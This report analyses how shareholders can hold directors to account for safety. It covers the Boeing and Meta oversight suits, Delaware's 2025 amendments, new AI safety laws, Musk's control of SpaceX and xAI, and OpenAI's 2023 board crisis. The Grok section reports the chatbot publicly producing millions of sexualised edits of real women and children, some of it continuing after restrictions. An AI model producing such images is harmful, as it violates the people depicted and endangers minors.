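Gaps in the records can be as useful to shareholders as the contents. If a company hands over its board minutes and none mention safety, a court can infer that the board did not discuss it. This inference was central to the Blue Bell case. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages before filing the complaint that survived a motion to dismiss.

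Meta's shareholders had to go to trial to get company records. Karen Sbriglio sued the directors in April 2018, within weeks of the announcement of a federal privacy investigation. Three other shareholders first went to court for records, and a judge paused Sbriglio's case while they did so. After a trial over the records alone, they won an order for them in June 2019, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), which lawyers for both sides drafted. Meta produced 33,888 pages between that month and May 2021. The shareholders filed their final complaint in November 2021, more than three and a half years after Sbriglio first sued.

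### Boeing's board before and after the first crash

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. New York's state retirement fund and a Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police sued Boeing's directors. The suit tested the oversight duty at a company with no controlling shareholder, where investors could also vote directors out.

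In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claim. Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiffs' specific allegations are true, so her ruling describes what the shareholders could plausibly prove. It is not a verdict after a trial. On those allegations, Boeing's board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash:

- No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.
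- The board did not discuss aircraft safety regularly, and its meetings tended to focus on production schedules and sales.
- Managers had no standing duty to report safety problems to the board. They decided what to pass on.
- The board had no way to receive employees' safety complaints, although some employees had raised concerns inside the company.

The Boeing case closely resembles Blue Bell, which Zurn relied on heavily. Boeing's directors had plenty of contact with management, but little of it was designed to tell them whether the planes were safe.

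After the first crash, which should have been a warning, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg assured directors that the 737 MAX was safe. The board waited weeks to hold a call about the crash and made attendance optional. According to the complaint, directors treated the disaster largely as a public relations and legal problem. In February 2019 they put off an internal investigation until the official ones had finished, and a second 737 MAX crashed the following month.

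Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board lacked a system and that it ignored warnings. Some of the evidence of bad faith came from directors' own statements. After the second crash, David Calhoun, the board's lead director, told reporters that the board had responded quickly to the first one, but Boeing's records appeared to contradict him.

The sides settled two months later for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers would pay Boeing, and neither the directors nor the company would pay anything, OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers agreed to ask for no more than 12.5% in fees and expenses, or about $29.7 million, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). That left Boeing with at least $207.8 million. Earlier that year Boeing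 had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the aircraft, so the settlement recovered only a small part of its losses.

Under the settlement, Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three directors with safety-related experience, according to Carrier Management (2021). It amended its bylaws to bar one person from being both chief executive and chair. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, describes a five-year ombudsperson programme through which employees could raise safety issues. The ombudsperson would report to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, so complaints would still pass through management before reaching directors.

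Boeing had begun some of these changes before it settled. In 2019 it separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, created a board committee on aerospace safety and dismissed Muilenburg. The settlement made some of them harder to reverse, but the evidence that the changes made Boeing safe is weak. Calhoun, whose public statements featured in the court's ruling, became chief executive in January 2020. Four years later, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and federal inspectors found widespread quality-control failures at Boeing.

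### The privacy suit against Meta's directors

Meta's shareholders sued over privacy, but their case is the closest test so far of the oversight duty at a company that builds frontier AI and has a controlling shareholder. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, accepted an FTC order restricting how it handled users' data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on roughly 87 million users. The FTC said Facebook had violated the order, and the company paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle.

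The shareholders mainly alleged that the directors had let Facebook break the 2012 order, that Zuckerberg had sold shares while he had inside knowledge of the privacy problems, and that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect him from personal liability. If the last claim was true, public shareholders had covered most of the cost of protecting the company's controller. The directors denied all the claims and said they had acted in good faith.

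The Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to proceed in May 2023. The shareholders' lawyers then questioned 26 witnesses, including Zuckerberg, and four attempts at mediation failed. The judge also partly granted a request for sanctions over lost evidence against two defendants, Meta's former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and former director Jeffrey Zients, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*.

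The trial began on July 16, 2025. It was the first trial of a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The sides settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg had to testify. The settlement amount stayed secret until November 20. The court approved the settlement in April 2026.

The settlement was worth $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought. They had sought at least $7 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), or $8 billion according to DLA Piper (2025). Under the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2025), the directors' insurers paid the full settlement, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing.

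The lawyers received about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million in expenses, according to Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy*. That leaves Meta with about $132 million, equal to 14 hours of its 2025 operating profit. The money went to the company, not to shareholders or the users whose data Cambridge Analytica had obtained.

Meta also agreed to several changes in governance:

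- A board committee will receive a summary of identified privacy problems every quarter, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously.
- Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether a director has a conflict of interest.
- Directors will have their own code of conduct.
- Meta's chief legal officer, or someone the officer designates, must approve executives' pre-arranged share sales, and executives can change or end those plans early only once a year.

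Removing Zuckerberg's say over directors' conflicts of interest fixes an obvious weakness, since he had been judging the people who supervise him. The quarterly reports may matter more in a future lawsuit because, if the summaries are accurate, directors will find it harder to claim they did not know about a serious privacy problem. However, the reports to the board must cover privacy, but not whether an AI model is dangerous.

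### What control changed

| | Boeing | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholder | None | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Central complaint | Board did not monitor aircraft safety | Board let the company break a privacy order and overpaid to protect Zuckerberg |
| How far the suit went | Survived a motion to dismiss | Reached the second day of trial |
| Settlement | $237.5 million | $190 million |
| Who paid | Directors' insurers | Directors' insurers |
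| Effect on board membership | Another director with relevant experience, and at least three with safety experience | No required change |
| Chief executive as chair | Barred by the bylaws | Still allowed |

Zuckerberg's control probably did not make the suit harder to bring. It may even have helped the plaintiffs, who could question the directors' loyalty as well as their attention to risk by claiming that the company spent money to protect its controller. Boeing's shareholders had no comparable argument. The two cases differ in too many other ways, including subject matter and evidence, for their results to show the effect of control.

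Zuckerberg's voting control limited what a settlement could achieve at Meta. Boeing's investors could vote against directors who ignored the reforms, but Meta's public shareholders cannot remove a director without Zuckerberg's votes. PPC Land reports that Meta acknowledged the litigation as a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors since 2018. Those directors still depend on Zuckerberg's votes, so the suit left his power intact. It was still more necessary at Meta than at Boeing, because Meta's shareholders had no other way to make directors answer for the harm.

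Alphabet's founders faced similar pressure from a derivative suit over the company's antitrust problems, and they too kept their votes. To settle the suit, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a board committee for risk and compliance.

Insurance weakens the deterrent in all these cases, because a director who expects an insurer to pay has less to fear from a large settlement, especially one with no admission of fault. Directors still face years of litigation, embarrassing disclosures and questioning under oath, which may worry them more than money does. Insurers could restore some of the deterrent by charging companies with poor safety oversight more or refusing to cover them.

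### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware changed its corporate law while the Meta case was heading for trial. Tesla and SpaceX had already moved their legal homes to Texas, and press reports in early 2025 said Meta was also considering leaving Delaware. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), signed that March, made it easier for companies to defend deals with their controlling shareholders and harder for shareholders to obtain company records.

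Under a 2024 ruling about the dating company Match Group, a deal that favoured a controller received the courts' usual deference only if it was approved by both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the votes cast by shareholders unconnected to the controller. SB 21 requires only one of these approvals, unless the controller is taking the company private. It also strengthens the presumption that a listed company's directors are independent if the board has judged them so under stock exchange rules.

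SB 21 did not change the duty of oversight. Its new protection covers deals that have been approved, so it does not cover a board that never monitors safety. It could matter, though, for a claim like the one over Facebook's FTC settlement. SB 21 treats a transaction as a controller's deal if it gives the controller a benefit that other shareholders do not receive. If a court accepted that a settlement shielding the controller from personal liability fits that description, the company could defend the settlement by showing that a properly informed committee of directors with no stake in the outcome had approved it, even if other shareholders had not voted on it.

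The limits on records affect safety claims more directly. Shareholders can still inspect board minutes, papers that directors received in connection with board decisions, and questionnaires on directors' independence. They usually cannot get emails. To get anything beyond the standard list, they must show a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential to their purpose. But if a company lacks minutes or other basic records, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

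A case like Blue Bell's could still succeed under these rules, because it relied on the lack of safety discussions in the minutes. Proving that directors ignored a warning may become harder. At Boeing, messages between directors and management helped show what the board knew after the first crash and how it responded. Directors who discuss an AI incident by email and leave it out of the minutes could now be harder to hold to account. That would also be risky for them, because minutes with no discussion of safety support a claim that the board had no system for overseeing it.

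The bill's supporters argued that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable and too generous to plaintiffs' lawyers. Critics replied that the state was giving up investors' protections to keep powerful founders from leaving. A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the law as unconstitutional, arguing that it took away the Court of Chancery's traditional power to remedy unfair dealing and wrongly applied to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026, without deciding whether the law was wise.

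The new rules did not apply to the Meta suit because SB 21 exempted cases already pending in mid-February 2025. That exemption will not cover later suits against Meta's directors. SpaceX's shareholders face different obstacles, since Texas lets companies set a minimum stake for bringing derivative suits and SpaceX requires arbitration.

### Public benefit corporations and the people outside

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with those of the public, if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, a combined stake of $2 million is enough, so going public would allow many more investors to bring this claim.

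The threshold applies to claims about balancing but does not appear to cover ordinary oversight claims. A smaller shareholder could therefore still argue that the directors of a public benefit corporation ignored a serious danger in bad faith. That shareholder would need to overcome the same obstacles as Boeing's and Meta's investors did.

Only shareholders can bring these claims, so people harmed by a product cannot use either route unless they own enough shares. Even then, the damages would go to the company. The Blue Bell and Boeing suits sought compensation for the companies' losses rather than for the deaths.

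James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with investments across the market, sued Meta's directors, arguing that they should consider the damage the company's business did to the rest of his portfolio. The Court of Chancery dismissed his case in 2024, holding that directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. Harm to outsiders matters in such a suit only if it also harms the company.

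Outsiders and governments can sue the company itself, and their claims can be far larger than shareholders'. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reports that a judge approved Meta's child-safety settlement in August 2026, including about $17 billion in payments to states and territories. That is roughly 90 times the size of the privacy settlement with shareholders. A loss that large could give shareholders grounds to sue directors who knowingly ignored the problem.

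### Whether AI laws make directors easier to sue

Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly let a company break the law much more harshly than directors who misjudge a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's board had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because weighing such risks is part of the directors' job. In 2022 it similarly dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers suffered a major cyberattack. The shareholders alleged serious neglect, including a company password of "solarwinds123", but did not tie the board's conduct to a violation of law, and the court found no bad faith.

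Until recently, few laws specified how a developer had to test a frontier model or when it had to keep one off the market, so AI safety was more like cybersecurity at SolarWinds than food safety at Blue Bell. A board that accepted a high risk of disaster could defend its decision as a business judgment. The Meta case was stronger because the FTC order gave the directors a specific legal obligation to monitor.

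California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes obligations of that kind on frontier AI developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

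The law's rules on whistleblowers could matter even more to a shareholder suit. A large developer must give relevant employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. At least every quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report accusing one of them of wrongdoing does not go to that person. If this system works as California requires, directors of a large AI developer will find it harder to argue, as Boeing's directors could, that managers had not told them about employees' concerns.

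SB 53 has weaknesses as a basis for oversight claims. Each developer writes its own framework, so a vague one gives directors less to violate. Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Shareholders could still cite a violation as evidence of bad faith, but they would need a larger loss to make a derivative suit worthwhile. That loss might come from an accident, a lost contract or a product the company had to withdraw, so the suit would come after the harm, as it did at Boeing.

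New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to follow published safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act's shorter reporting deadline gives boards a stronger reason to insist on hearing about incidents quickly. Illinois's SB 315 would likewise help shareholders only if it gives developers binding duties that their directors could knowingly ignore.

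The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, so the accord does not create the kind of legal duty that Meta's shareholders could rely on under the FTC order.

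The committee and auditor could still help either side in a lawsuit. A working committee helps directors show that they have a monitoring system, which weakens a claim like the one in Blue Bell. But if the auditor reports a serious danger to the committee and the directors do nothing, shareholders have a record showing that the directors ignored a warning. A company that falsely tells investors it has kept the promise could also face a claim under securities law.

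As of early October 2026, no one appears to have sued directors for failing to oversee the safety of a frontier AI model. Investors have sued companies, accusing them of exaggerating what their AI can do, but those cases concern misleading statements to the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer potential plaintiffs than a listed company, and their investors may be reluctant to sue a business whose shares they hope to sell at a higher price. Shareholders of a listed company would still need evidence that directors knew of a danger or made no attempt to monitor it, as well as a loss large enough to justify years of litigation.

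## SpaceX and xAI under one controlling founder

SpaceX's shareholders have fewer ways to challenge their board than shareholders of Meta or Alphabet do. Elon Musk holds more than four-fifths of the votes, and the company's rules restrict lawsuits and shareholder proposals that investors elsewhere can bring. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, since February 2026, so the same rules determine who can hold xAI's leaders to account.

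### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 xAI had dropped that status without announcing it, and CNBC reported the change in August 2025. Meanwhile, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission.

The change probably made little difference to who could correct xAI's board, since Musk controlled the company in either form. But its directors lost a legal reason they could have used to put safety ahead of profit.

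In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that press reports said valued xAI at about $250 billion. SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control, meaning Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. After the second deal, investors could get a vote on how xAI was run only by owning shares in SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company. SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, lets it carry on any lawful business and states no public benefit.

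Eleven days after the purchase, Gould and Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* that SpaceX was considering supervoting shares for its stock market listing. It listed on Nasdaq in June, selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each. The banks running the sale then bought another 83.3 million, which brought the total raised to about $86 billion. Before the sale, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the money it expected to raise from public shareholders, partly to repay debt held by X Corp and xAI's investors.

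### Musk's hold on the board

Musk held about 82.3% of the votes in SpaceX when its share sale closed on June 15, 2026. The draft prospectus of June 3 gave his voting power as 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares available to them. The final prospectus of June 12 repeated those figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX confirmed at the closing that the banks had bought all the extra shares.

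Reported figures varied at earlier stages of the listing. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave about 79%. Sen, Kerber and McGee cited 83.8% from a May 4 filing, and Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) gave 85% later in May.

SpaceX has the same one-vote Class A and ten-vote Class B shares as Meta. Its target valuation of $1.75 trillion implies about 13 billion shares at the offering price. Musk reportedly owns about 42% of the equity. Together with his share of the votes, that fits a company with roughly 8 billion Class A shares and 5 billion Class B shares:

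8 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 58 billion votes.

The shares sold in June carry only about 1% of those votes, so even a record offering barely diluted Musk's control.

The charter also protects Musk's control if he sells shares. Class B holders vote separately to elect at least 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, even if only one Class B share remains. On a nine-member board, they would elect five directors, and all shareholders would vote together on the other four. At Meta, Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough shares. Musk could sell until he had a minority of SpaceX's total votes and still choose most of the board, as long as he held more Class B shares than everyone else combined.

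SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk or his permitted transferees. Other insiders can keep their Class B shares, but any they sell become one-vote shares. Axios reported in May that the shares would keep their extra votes if Musk was the buyer. The June 15 charter lists no such general exception, although other Class B holders can, with the board's approval, sign agreements that let Musk direct their votes.

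These rights do not expire after a set number of years, or when Musk leaves, dies or falls below a minimum stake. Relatives who inherit his Class B shares keep ten votes per share and can pass the shares on to their own relatives. The charter's definition of family includes former spouses, siblings and siblings' descendants. The charter has no equivalent of the clause that ends Page's and Brin's extra votes after they die.

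SpaceX could also raise money without reducing Musk's voting power, because its charter authorises 10 billion Class C shares that carry no votes. None were outstanding after the listing, but at the offering price they would be worth $1.35 trillion.

### Only Musk can dismiss Musk

Under the charter's most unusual term, Musk serves as chairman and chief executive for as long as he is willing. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires a majority of the Class B votes, which he holds, in addition to any approval by the directors.

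Founders with supervoting shares don't normally have this protection. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk explained in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* that boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and controllers rely on their power to replace the board. The difference could matter in a crisis, because Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg over a reckless release, and he would have to remove them publicly to get his job back. SpaceX's directors cannot force Musk to do the same.

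The directors can still overrule Musk on a particular decision. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) put the chief executive under the board's control, so a majority of directors could order the company to withhold a Grok model. But the charter lets shareholders act by written consent, so Musk could respond by removing all the directors at once.

The board also has less formal independence than it could. As a controlled company, SpaceX can claim exemptions from Nasdaq's independence rules, and it told investors that it intended to use them. Meta also qualifies for the exemptions, but nearly all its directors count as independent.

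In another clause, SpaceX gives up any claim to business opportunities its directors come across, unless a director receives one expressly and solely in a SpaceX role. Musk also runs Tesla, which develops AI and robots. If SpaceX's board rejected a risky AI project, that might not stop him from pursuing a similar one elsewhere.

### Limits on meetings, proposals and lawsuits

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. A higher court later reversed that ruling. In 2025 Texas passed laws that let listed companies restrict shareholder lawsuits and proposals, and SpaceX's bylaws include both kinds of restriction.

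Musk can call a special shareholder meeting by himself. Other shareholders need to own half of all the voting shares, the highest threshold Texas permits; the state's default is 10%. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so the other shareholders could reach it in theory, but they would need about 86% of the shares Musk does not own, and he could then outvote them at the meeting. Under the bylaws, they also cannot request a meeting from 90 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting until the next annual meeting takes place.

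To submit a shareholder proposal at SpaceX, an investor needs at least $1 million in stock or 3% of the company, according to To Vima. Under the federal rule adopted in 2020, $2,000 of stock held for three years was enough. The Texas law also requires proponents to hold their shares for six months before the meeting and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of SpaceX's votes, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without soliciting him, and on a literal reading soliciting him alone would be enough.

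A pension fund can easily meet the $1 million minimum, but it excludes many of the individuals and small religious investors who file proposals at other companies. Musk does not have to meet it, because the bylaws let him put nominees and other business before the annual meeting without following the procedures required of other shareholders.

A shareholder must own 3% of SpaceX to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Tully (2026), in *'It's crazy': SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, put that stake at $45 billion or more at the expected valuation and suggested that only Musk was likely to own enough. Musk would normally be the target of such a suit. Even if a shareholder meets the threshold, Texas law applies a presumption in the directors' favour. To overcome it, shareholders generally have to prove fraud, intentional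 misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, which leaves little room for a claim that directors neglected their oversight duty.

SpaceX shareholders must take their claims to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, and they cannot bring class actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission long opposed mandatory arbitration clauses but reversed its position in September 2025. Arbitration is usually confidential and allows very limited appeals. The Boeing suit produced a public ruling that described, meeting by meeting, what directors had failed to ask about safety, while an arbitration against SpaceX's directors might produce nothing the public could read.

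Tully quotes Adam Moskowitz, a class-action lawyer, who called the arbitration process rigged in companies' favour. Moskowitz earns his living from the suits that arbitration replaces, so he is not a neutral source. But SpaceX itself warned in its prospectus that the arbitration clause could limit shareholders' ability to pursue claims and make those claims more expensive.

The clause applies to people only as shareholders. It does not stop regulators from investigating, and it does not cover a non-shareholder who is harmed by a Grok model and sues xAI.

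### A pension fund after an AI accident

Suppose a pension fund bought 1% of SpaceX's Class A shares in June 2026. That is about 80 million shares, worth $10.8 billion at the offering price, and it gives the fund 0.6% of all SpaceX's shares and about 0.14% of the votes. Suppose then that in November a new Grok model helps criminals shut down a hospital network, and reporters learn that xAI skipped its usual tests to release the model sooner.

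| Action | What it takes | Can the fund do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a report on model testing | $1 million in shares for six months, and solicitation of 67% of the votes | Yes, but Musk can defeat the proposal |
| Nominate a director | Notice between February 19 and March 21, 2027, for a June meeting | Yes, but Musk's votes decide the election |
| Call a special meeting | About 6.5 billion shares | No, it has about one share for every 81 required |
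| Inspect company records | Shares held for six months, and a proper purpose | Probably, from mid-December, but usually not emails |
| Bring a derivative suit | About 390 million shares | Not alone |
| Claim compensation for misleading statements | Evidence that SpaceX misled investors and caused a loss | Yes, but only in arbitration and only for itself |
| Dismiss Musk | A majority of Class B votes | No |

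The fund's best chance of a formal remedy might be to join with four others of the same size. Together they would have just over 3% of the shares, enough to bring a derivative suit if the company's rules let them combine their holdings. But any money would go to SpaceX, and if the settlement matched Boeing's $237.5 million, the fund's indirect share would be about $1.5 million. A 10% fall in the share price after the accident would have cost it more than $1 billion.

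The fund could recover more money by suing for its own losses, but it would have to show that SpaceX had misled investors, perhaps by falsely stating that it tested every model. The claim would be weaker if the prospectus had accurately warned that AI products might cause harm. The fund would also pay its own legal costs, without a class of other investors to share them.

Proposals would take at least seven months to reach a vote, assuming SpaceX holds its 2027 meeting in June. In the meantime, the fund could publish the result as a measure of discontent, as investors do at Meta. It could also sell its shares, complain to regulators or ask for a private meeting with directors. A large investor may well get that meeting, but the directors would not need its votes to keep their seats.

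### Did investors agree to this?

Some of the largest US pension investors objected before the listing. On May 13, CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk and two of his senior colleagues. Tully quotes them as calling SpaceX's governance structure the most "management-favorable" ever brought to US markets at such a scale. They complained that other shareholders would bear most of the economic risk without a say, and that Musk could lose his job only if he voted for his own removal. They also said that, to their knowledge, no major US company had gone public with mandatory arbitration.

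The signatories relied on press reports, but all the terms they had criticised appeared in the prospectus a week later. New York State, which objected to the 3% threshold, had helped bring the Boeing suit through its retirement fund. Under SpaceX's rules, the fund would have needed a far larger stake to do so.

The Council of Institutional Investors raised similar objections in a June 9 letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026). *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Open MIC, argued that investors have the most leverage before a listing, while companies are still writing their rules. SpaceX's buyers did not use that leverage, and the offering went ahead with the terms in place.

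SpaceX's defenders can reply that nobody was deceived, because the first page of the draft prospectus gave Musk's share of the votes and said that he would control the election of the whole board. Some investors wanted him to have that control. Joel Shulman of the investment firm ERShares told reporters that he was comfortable with it and regarded Musk as a uniquely capable builder, according to To Vima. Supporters also make the usual argument that founder control protects long-term projects, such as reaching Mars.

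Investors who bought SpaceX shares accepted Musk's voting control, so they have little ground to complain about it later. Under Musk, SpaceX had developed reusable rockets and the world's largest satellite internet network, which gave buyers a reason to trust him. But xAI joined SpaceX only four months before the listing, so that record is mostly about rockets and satellites, and it is weak evidence of how well he will judge when an AI model is safe to release. Investors also cannot consent on behalf of people outside the company, who may suffer most from an accident.

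Musk once described a reason to limit his voting power. In 2024 he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, which he said would give him influence but not control "even if I go bonkers", as Gould and Ludlow recalled. He has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX.

Index funds further weaken the argument from consent. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500. Once a company joins a major index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares whatever their managers think of its governance, and they cannot sell in protest while still tracking the index. Millions of people with workplace pensions then own part of the company without having chosen it. They can move to another fund, but few workers will change their retirement plan because of one company's charter.

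The firms that compile indexes therefore decide whether index funds buy the shares. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with unequal voting rights from joining the S&P 500, but it lifted the bar in 2023. Such a bar gives founders a financial reason to offer better terms, because joining an index brings a large group of guaranteed buyers. Without it, a company can expect those buyers even if every investor who reads the charter refuses the shares. Investors who choose their own stocks can still demand a lower price for weak voting rights, though heavy buying by index funds may offset part of the discount.

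### Who made xAI restrict Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI was still a separate private company at the time and joined SpaceX less than six weeks later.

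| Date in January 2026 | Government action | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India orders X to act within 72 hours, and French ministers refer the images to prosecutors | |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, demands an explanation | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
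| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users |

Pressure from governments and regulators was the main reason for the change. The first restriction followed a week of official demands, and the much broader one followed two national bans and a formal investigation that could lead to large fines. X was also facing heavy public criticism, so the timing alone does not prove the cause. But X's January 14 announcement included blocks on generating such images in places where they were illegal, which suggests that X was responding to legal pressure.

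Musk presumably approved the restrictions, since he controlled both xAI and X, but he did not lead the call for them. He had responded to some of the edited images with laughing emojis and called the British government's threats an excuse for censorship. No public account shows that xAI's directors forced a change. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, a severe penalty because it would have cost them access to most smartphones, but both companies kept the apps available.

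The regulators only partly succeeded. Reuters journalists tested Grok after the new restrictions and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when the journalists told it that the subjects had not consented. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26, and French police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, the day after SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI. SpaceX's shareholders now bear any resulting fines, and people other than Musk own about 58% of the company.

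## OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI has no controlling founder. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors choose their own successors. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not have the votes to stop them. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had opposed him left the board.

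### A board with no shareholders behind it

OpenAI incorporated in December 2015 as a Delaware nonstock corporation, a form that has no shareholders, according to the certificate of incorporation it filed with California's charity registry (OpenAI, 2017). It had no voting members either, so the directors filled board vacancies themselves.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and sold investors a right to capped profits. By January 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in three rounds, with its return on the first $1 billion capped at $20 billion. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's suit over these changes.

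Investors could not nominate directors to the nonprofit's board, call a board meeting or vote anyone out. They also had little ground to complain about lost profit, because the subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's charitable mission first, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's later restructuring. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On paper, the directors could give up any amount of revenue for safety, but no member or shareholder could replace them if they neglected it.

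### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

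Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley cast those votes. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. The four also removed Brockman from the board, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do to a fellow director. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

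Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision. Talks broke down on Sunday night, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff began signing a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Besides loyalty, employees had a financial motive. Investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

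Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.

The directors later explained themselves more fully. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and drew much of its evidence from Murati.

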